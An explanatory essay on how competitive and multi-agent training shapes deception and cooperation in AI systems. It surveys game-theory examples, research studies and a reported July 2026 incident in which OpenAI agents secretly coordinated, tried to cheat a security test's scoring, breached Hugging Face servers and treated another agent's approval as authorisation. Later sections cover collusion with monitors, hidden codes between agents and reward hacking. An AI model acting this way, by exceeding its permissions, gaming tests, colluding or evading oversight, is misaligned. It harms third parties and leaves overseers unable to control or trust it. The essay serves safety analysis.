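Players can gain by deceiving each other in Kuhn poker, one of the training games in *SPIRAL* and *MARSHAL*. The deck has a King, a Queen and a Jack. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player can then bet another chip or check (bet nothing). After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or match the bet, in which case the higher card wins.

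Suppose the second player has the Queen. The first player is equally likely to have the King or the Jack, and should bet with the King. An honest player checks with the Jack and loses one chip, while a bluffer bets and hopes the opponent folds. The table shows the first player's average result in chips.

| How often the first player bets with the Jack | If the Queen always folds to a bet | If the Queen always matches a bet |
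|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | +0.50 |
| One time in three | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Always | +1.00 | 0 |

An opponent who knows that the first player never bluffs will fold to every bet, so the first player wins only one chip with the King and loses one with the Jack. Bluffing one time in three guarantees the first player an average of a third of a chip per hand, whatever the opponent does. Always bluffing is no better than never bluffing, because the opponent can match every bet. So a learner that masters the game has to learn to mislead its opponent some of the time.

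Reliability can pay when players meet again and both can gain. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the cooperator with nothing, so defecting is better in a single round. Now suppose that each round has a probability δ of leading to another, and that both players stop cooperating for good after a betrayal. The expected totals are

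always cooperating = 3 / (1 − δ)

betraying at once = 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is better whenever δ is above one third. If δ is 0.9, it earns 30 and betrayal earns 13.

### Apples and wolves

Real learners have to discover how to cooperate or fight, as well as which to choose. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies this with two simulated games. In one, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

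Agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone, since one agent couldn't have collected them all. Every agent had a rival throughout training, so the difference in aggression came from the supply of apples and how long a hit removed the rival.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both earn points if both are nearby when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more when joint captures earned a bigger bonus. Their cooperation doesn't help the prey, and learners that cooperate with each other may still harm outsiders.

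Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the larger network was better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game, which was aiming at a rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. The comparison covered only two network sizes, both tiny, but the result is a reason to doubt that more capable learners will generally become either kinder or more hostile.

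Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, the opposite of what the prisoner's dilemma calculation suggests. That calculation assumes players anticipate retaliation, but these agents treated each other as part of the environment and didn't reason about how a rival would respond to what they learned.

### Bargaining under three rewards

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested competition more cleanly by changing only the reward in a bargaining game. Two players discuss how to divide a few books, hats and balls, which they value differently, and then each privately submits a claim. If the claims are incompatible, neither gets any items.

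If X is a player's own points and Y is the other player's, the reward is

X + λY

With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = 0 each player is rewarded only for its own points, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum. In each round of training, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average rewards.

| Reward | Average score against itself | Average score with people |
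|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 before, 12.1 after | 4.6 before, 11.6 after |
| Own points only (λ = 0) | 0.4 before, 5.8 after | 0.8 before, 4.9 after |
| Zero-sum (λ = −1) | Always 0 | No reliable agreements in early tests |

Zero-sum training made the model better at reaching agreements with itself, but the model didn't improve against GPT-4. This fits a result from game theory that fully rational players gain nothing by talking in a two-player zero-sum game, because neither has any reason to believe the other. The comparison is imperfect because so few zero-sum games ended with a positive score that the researchers also trained on some games with a score of zero.

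Messages became more accurate under the other two rewards. GPT-4 checked them for false claims about an item's value, impossible proposals and proposals that broke an agreement. The share of messages with such a problem fell from 27% to 6% when players were rewarded only for their own points, and from 24% to 4% when they shared a goal. Much of this drop probably came from fewer mistakes rather than less lying, because the untrained model often invented items and reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games.

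In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook found the opposite in the same bargaining game. Their much smaller networks learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could later concede them. Both results could be right if weak negotiators gain most from becoming accurate and stronger ones then find that lying helps them, but neither experiment tested this.

### The dispute over CICERO

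Diplomacy is a harder test of honesty, because players need allies but can break any promise. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022, Meta's CICERO ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game in an online league. Its developers described it as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. They designed it to base its messages on the moves it was planning at the time, although it could change its plans later.

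Peter Park and colleagues disputed this description in *AI Deception* (2023). In one of their examples, CICERO, playing France, planned with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there. The plan came before the promise, so CICERO's developers have a weaker case for saying that it hadn't lied than if it had promised sincerely and later changed its mind.

CICERO may be less skilled at deception than its reputation suggests. In a later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between CICERO and people. CICERO usually outplayed the people through strategy, but it had difficulty deceiving and persuading them.

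CICERO is weak evidence that competitive training teaches either deception or honesty. Its planning system learned partly through self-play, but its language model learned to negotiate by imitating human players, who often lie in Diplomacy.

### An audience that can't check

The best-known evidence that competition makes language models deceptive is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou had two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winning version and, in a second method, to predict the audience's comments as well.

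Another model, GPT-4o, looked for harmful content before and after training. The table gives the results for the second method.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of a product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
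| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But some of the changes are very small. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the paper's abstract is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more pitches in 1,024. Three checks of the untrained model's pitches varied more than that, from 1.76% to 2.54%. The abstract also pairs this rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the paper's tables list that increase under the other training method.

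Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence. The number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. For example, one trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78. But Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

El and Zou got mixed results when they described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. On average, populism and misrepresentation still rose by almost a fifth, disinformation in campaign statements didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

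The baseline was the same model before training, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the harm. The audience chose between messages without checking them against the product description or news story, so an appealing but made-up claim could win. A model that wrote one pitch at a time and earned a reward for each sale would have much the same reason to exaggerate. Training that model on the same products would be the obvious control.

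### Does lying spread beyond the game?

Hidden-role games reward deception more directly, because one team wins by hiding its members' roles. He et al. tested whether training on such games changed a model's honesty in other settings. They used 290 conversations from a test called AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user, such as a faulty zip on a product.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Concealed or evaded the problem | Lied outright |
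|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning players | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Imitation made the model more truthful. Reinforcement learning on wins and losses then replaced many lies with evasions, but didn't significantly change how often the model told the truth. Monitoring only for false statements would therefore make the model seem more honest, even though users would be no more likely to hear about the zip.

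Its play changed in a similar way. After 240 steps, hidden players made fewer statements they knew to be false (7% of speeches, down from 13% after imitation) but accused more players they knew to be innocent (40%, up from 22%). He and colleagues point out that the record of the game can refute a false claim of fact but not a suspicion.

The same reward made the other team more open. In Werewolf, the Seer is a villager who secretly learns each night whether one player is a werewolf. After training, Seers shared what they had found in 63% of speeches, up from 35%. Against an unfamiliar opponent, the majority team's win rate rose from 40.8% to 57.2% over the first 180 steps, while the hidden team's stayed at 37.5%. The model seems to have learned to deceive its training opponent in particular, while its cooperative skills were more general.

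Rewarding models only for winning can also be too vague a signal to teach much deception, honesty or cooperation. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on similar games against fixed players. When the reward depended only on the result, the average reward in Werewolf rose to about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for identifying which side each player was on in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Models also learned to sway other players' votes when rewarded directly for doing so.

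### Attackers and defenders

A zero-sum game gives the players no reason to be honest with each other, but it can still benefit someone outside the game. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used such a game to make models safer for their users.

1. The attacker gets a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious.
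2. The defender, which is the same model in another role, answers.
3. A separate judge model decides whether the request and the answer were harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns points for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. The attacker earns points when the defender fails.

Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The paper also proves that, in a simplified version of the game, the defender's answers are safe at equilibrium. In that version, a refusal scores zero, so the defender does better to refuse than to give an answer with a negative score. The proof guarantees only that the judge would rate the answers as safe, and training may never reach equilibrium.

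The researchers compared self-play with a single-agent baseline in which the defender trained alone on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Self-play and baseline training both also included ordinary conversation.

| Test | Original model | Defender trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
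| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play was clearly better on three of the four tests. The self-play model was only slightly less helpful, answering 96.9% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 98.8% for the defender trained alone. Attack success also fell when other judges did the scoring, so the improvement wasn't specific to the judge used in training. But an attack that unfolds over several messages still worked 66% of the time, down from 76%.

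Part of the benefit may come from more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a defender that didn't learn used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks. A fixed collection of equally varied attacks might therefore have closed some of the gap.

Self-play also taught the model to deceive, because the same network played both attacker and defender, and as the attacker it practised disguising harmful requests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use these disguised requests against less secure models. The training still made the model safer because the rules rewarded the defender for resisting deception, and the judge could usually recognise a harmful answer.

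### Answers that people can check

Competition can also make correct answers easier to recognise. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model solely to get the right answers to school mathematics problems, with no opponent. The model became accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes.

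The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model acts as both a helpful prover, which tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover, which tries to convince it with wrong ones. After each round, a new verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier provers.

A prover gets a reward of −1 for a solution that the verifier scores below the batch average. If the score is above average, the reward is the difference when the solution suits the prover's role, and minus the difference when it doesn't. For example, a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average gives the sneaky prover a reward of 0.8, but would give the helpful prover −0.8.

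Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. By the end, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. But because it was also trained for clarity, it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people found fewer of them, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

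Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right, which is much closer to the incentive in *Moloch's Bargain*. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but in a pilot study with similar flaws, people showed no significant improvement at judging the solutions.

So the helpful prover's clarity depended on a reward for being correct as well as convincing, and on a verifier that kept learning from attempts to fool it. Both require problems with known answers, which are common in school mathematics but rare in negotiations and campaign speeches.

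## What changes for safety as frontier training becomes multi-agent?

Leading laboratories now run their strongest language models in groups, and at least two companies also train models to work in groups. When a company runs a hundred copies of a finished model on one problem, the copies exchange messages but none of them learns. In joint training, however, the results of the group's work change the network, so the model can acquire habits of dealing with other agents. Companies have disclosed little about their joint training, but most of what they have described is cooperative training.

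### What the laboratories disclose

The Chinese company Moonshot has been the most open about its multi-agent training. Its Kimi K2.5 model can coordinate a task by creating sub-agents and giving each one a part. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot trains the coordinator by reinforcement learning and reports swarms of up to 100 sub-agents taking 1,500 coordinated steps. Creating a sub-agent is one of the actions the coordinator can choose.

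A coordinator could learn to start dozens of sub-agents that achieve nothing. The training discourages this with a measure called critical steps, which penalises work that only looks parallel. For example, three sub-agents that each take ten steps can finish a thirty-step job in the time it takes to do ten steps. Adding thirty more that wait for the first three would not finish the job any sooner.

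A coordinator can also learn to manage sub-agents that don't change, so training one doesn't require all the agents to learn together. The arrangement is cooperative because the sub-agents work on parts of one task.

OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through a collaboration tool. A model can use the tool to launch a few sub-agents, divide the work and exchange information with them, as OpenAI explains in its technical report on a security incident in July 2026.

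OpenAI has also run much larger groups. In September 2026, roughly 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, by proving that the smooth motion of an idealised fluid can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), some groups of agents tried to prove that this never happens while others tried to prove that it can. The groups were not simply competing, because the researchers later collected the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the others. The successful effort took about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's account covers how the agents ran but not whether they were trained together.

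Much less is public about Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users create sub-agents, but the survey treats this as evidence about the product, not about how Anthropic trains its models. For Google, the nearest example is a safety research talk, which doesn't show how Google trains Gemini. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025), by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes training an attacker and a defender against each other, much as Liu, Jiang and colleagues did. The method reduced harmful outputs by 95% and increased refusals by 5%.

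The training that companies have disclosed for ordinary work is cooperative, while the competitive examples involve attack and defence. This pattern rests on very few disclosures, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods private.

### How much credit do the other agents deserve?

In an interview with Patel (2026, *Noam Brown*), Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, described a group of agents as a way to get more thinking done in less time. A model usually does better if it thinks for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. A group is faster, but it is less efficient because no single agent has all the context.

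许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* is a Chinese summary and translation of the interview. In this account, Brown gave the use of many agents at most 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof. He attributed the result mainly to a very capable general model that can work for a long time. He said that on some tests, four agents finish in half the time one agent needs, at twice the cost.

The 10% is Brown's judgement, not a measurement. OpenAI hadn't tried the problem with a single agent, so there is no baseline for comparison here either.

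There is a reasonable case for giving the group more credit. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), which would take one agent 41 years at an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second. A lone agent would probably need less time because it would duplicate less work, but the proof might still have been out of reach in practice. It's also hard to divide the credit into percentages, because the proof needed both a strong model and many agents. Ten thousand copies of a weak model would probably have failed.

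Even if the group was mostly responsible for the proof, the benefit came from running many agents at once, so the proof isn't evidence that learning alongside other agents made the model more capable.

### The July 2026 incident

Two months before the proof, other OpenAI agents formed a group that nobody had intended. Each was supposed to work alone on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to help analyse about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

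About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in shared software, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without some of its usual safeguards.

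Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would check their methods. METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. An agent could have more than one motive, and the researchers didn't check the labels in detail.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
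|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring software or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

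The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data. Other agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test run, another internal model found digital keys left by earlier agents and used them to create new administrator access. OpenAI found no effect on customer data. It locked away the research model and delayed its main training runs.

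Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

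### Did joint training have a part in it?

According to 许, Brown attributes the incident to misaligned models rather than the multi-agent design. OpenAI was testing the agents individually and hadn't given them a way to collaborate. On this view, well-behaved agents that found a message board would have ignored it or used it harmlessly.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue instead that making each agent safe isn't enough, because a group can develop dangerous abilities or goals that no member has. The point about abilities has some support from METR, which concluded that the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The problem may have started with misaligned models, but acting as a group made them much more dangerous.

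Training with other agents may also have contributed to the misalignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports rare cases during training in which agents without the collaboration tool found their own ways to communicate. An agent would leave a note in shared software, often for its own later use. Other agents found the note and used the same place to exchange information. Training then reinforced this behaviour.

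OpenAI found that, over one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the collaboration tool, where working with others is useful. Brown suspects the same, because the models had encountered other agents in training only in highly cooperative settings.

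If they are right, the incident is an example of transfer, which researchers looked for in hide-and-seek and language-model games, but here the agents carried over a habit of cooperating to a setting where OpenAI didn't want it. Ngo expected rivalry to teach agents to gather resources and build coalitions, but these agents did both after training that seems to have been mostly cooperative.

The evidence for this explanation is still limited. OpenAI looked for the pattern in old records after it knew what had happened, and METR's investigation did not cover the role of training. A simpler explanation is that an agent stuck on an impossible task has a reason to use any help it finds. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

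A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one would practise with the collaboration tool. Researchers would then leave a note from an unknown agent where each copy could find it. The copies would have to train on properly separated systems, because some of OpenAI's supposedly solo training accidentally became multi-agent when agents read each other's notes.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

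METR describes several cases in which agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the group. Some of the group's planned experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so some agents recruited others that had little working time left.

- One agent had permission to run an experiment only if it would accept "permadeath", meaning that it could never recover its task. It reasoned that its own chances were probably spoiled already, and went ahead.
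- Another agent promised to run a similar experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others. It decided to do so, although METR isn't certain that it followed through.
- A third agent still had a very large budget and at first thought the trade was a poor one. Others urged it on, and it concluded that the sacrifice was "rational". METR couldn't determine what happened next.
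- A fourth agent tested a way to restart its own environment and promised to report back. It never did, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

The agents weren't always willing to run risky experiments. One agent had proposed one such type of experiment, but it removed its own version minutes before finishing because it decided that the benefit was too small to risk failing the task.

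Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they believed the scoring software would fail them for having seen the answer. This makes their choices less dramatic but doesn't fully explain them. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and giving up that chance to run an experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. The agent should refuse if it counts only its own score, since it would gain nothing. If it counts everyone's score equally, it should accept, because the group can expect to gain one pass and lose only 0.05 of one.

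i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Models learn to be agreeable, so they may give in to pressure. They also learn from human writing, which contains many stories of self-sacrifice. Finally, joint training may have rewarded the group's success over the individual's. The first explanation fits the agents that gave in after others pressed them. The third predicts that a model trained without other agents would volunteer less often, which researchers could test.

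### Rewards that leave the method open

A reward usually specifies a result and leaves the learner to find a method. In an example from OpenAI, an agent in training had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine it was using, changed the time and received a reward. Nobody had asked it to take control of the machine, but the reward made similar behaviour more likely.

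Other agents make this problem worse by providing more ways to get the result. An agent can ask another one for the answer, use its access or persuade it to take a risk. Training can reinforce these methods even if the reward doesn't specify them. *Moloch's Bargain* found a related problem in models rewarded for winning over an audience that couldn't check their claims.

OpenAI is now adding graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. This should help, but it is hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts because users sometimes want the agent to find a shortcut. Brown also warns that punishing bad intentions in a model's written reasoning may teach the model to hide them instead of losing them.

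### Who is responsible for what a group does?

When a team shares one reward, it is difficult to tell which agents earned it. Suppose each of n agents adds an independent amount to the team's result, and each amount has variance v. The variance of the total is then nv, so the share that comes from any one agent is

v / nv = 1 / n

Each agent accounts for a quarter of the variation in results when there are four agents, and 1% when there are 100. If training reinforces everything the team did before a success, it will also reinforce any agents that cheated or did nothing.

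A standard remedy is to compare the team's result with the result it would have had without a particular agent:

credit for agent i = R(whole team) − R(team without i)

Measuring each agent's contribution by rerunning the task without it takes an extra run for every agent, which would use a lot of compute for a team of 100. The result can also be wrong. If two agents both find the same crucial fact, the team would succeed without either one, so neither gets any credit. If both make the same harmful mistake, neither gets any blame.

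People face a similar problem when they investigate harm. In a random sample of 30 agents from the July incident, METR found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. But that agent wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of many agents' discoveries. Hammond and colleagues point out that law and ethics don't yet have a clear way to assign responsibility for harm that no single AI system caused.

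Agents can also treat each other's approval as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no human had approved anything.

A problem can also go unaddressed when each member of a group leaves it for somebody else. METR found that in July, one agent considered reporting exposed passwords but decided this wasn't its task. Another saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted this on the message board instead of telling a person.

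Developers could make one agent in each team responsible for safety and give it a way to contact a human. An agent with a clear duty to report would have less reason to assume that another agent will act. The means of reporting matters too, because in July some of the few agents that thought about alerting a human saw no easy way to do it.

### Collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three types. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two drivers meet at a narrow gap and follow incompatible conventions. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate against people's wishes, as when trading programs keep prices high. The July incident is closest to collusion, although OpenAI wanted its agents to be isolated, not to compete.

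Collusion is a particular concern for safety because companies use some models to monitor others. A monitor that has learned to help every agent it interacts with may be lenient. METR faced this problem in its own investigation because it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, the model's analysis didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had deliberately lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed such a lie.

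Brown defends training agents to be highly cooperative. According to 许, he argues that the alternative is to train them to oppose and deceive each other, and that cooperation turns the problem of aligning a thousand agents into one of aligning a single group. He also says people at OpenAI disagree about this.

His argument is strongest if developers can solve the one remaining problem. If they can't, cooperation spreads the same fault through the group and removes the chance that one member will report another. Developers also have more than two options. OpenAI, for example, is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, so they can work with their assigned partners without obeying every agent they meet.

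Competition could also discourage collusion between a monitor and the agent it monitors. If the monitor gains exactly as much reward as the agent loses, they can't both increase their training rewards by colluding. But such training also gives the agent practice at avoiding detection, as happened with the attacker in Liu, Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

### Private codes

Agents that collude may also hide their communication through steganography, which means concealing a message inside something that looks innocent. For example, two agents could agree that starting a report with "However" means that a human is watching, and a monitor that read every word of the report would not detect the message.

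The agents in July had little need for such a code, because most of the time they weren't trying to hide from people. METR found many attempts to fool automated checks but only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid human detection. Some agents did add cryptographic signatures to their messages, but they did so to prove who had written them after a case of mistaken identity.

Even so, the researchers often found the messages hard to understand. The agents wrote in dense abbreviations and compressed many of their files. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. Other agents often seemed to understand a message immediately, even when it contained too little context for a human reader. METR suggests this is because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

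Agents could therefore develop a private language without intending to hide anything. If training rewarded them for finishing quickly, they might shorten their messages to save time, and each abbreviation would need to make sense only to another copy of the same model. Developers could test for this by giving the messages to an unrelated model and checking whether it could work out what the agents had agreed. This would extend the idea behind Kirchner and colleagues' verifier from mathematical solutions to conversations.

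### Testing the group

Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to deal with each other. ExploitGym, for example, was meant to measure what each agent could do alone. A model that behaves well by itself also needs tests in which another agent offers it a stolen password, falsely claims authority or asks it to sacrifice its own task.

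Safety depends on the instructions, software and monitoring around a model as well as on the model itself. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that system wasn't running on these tests in July.
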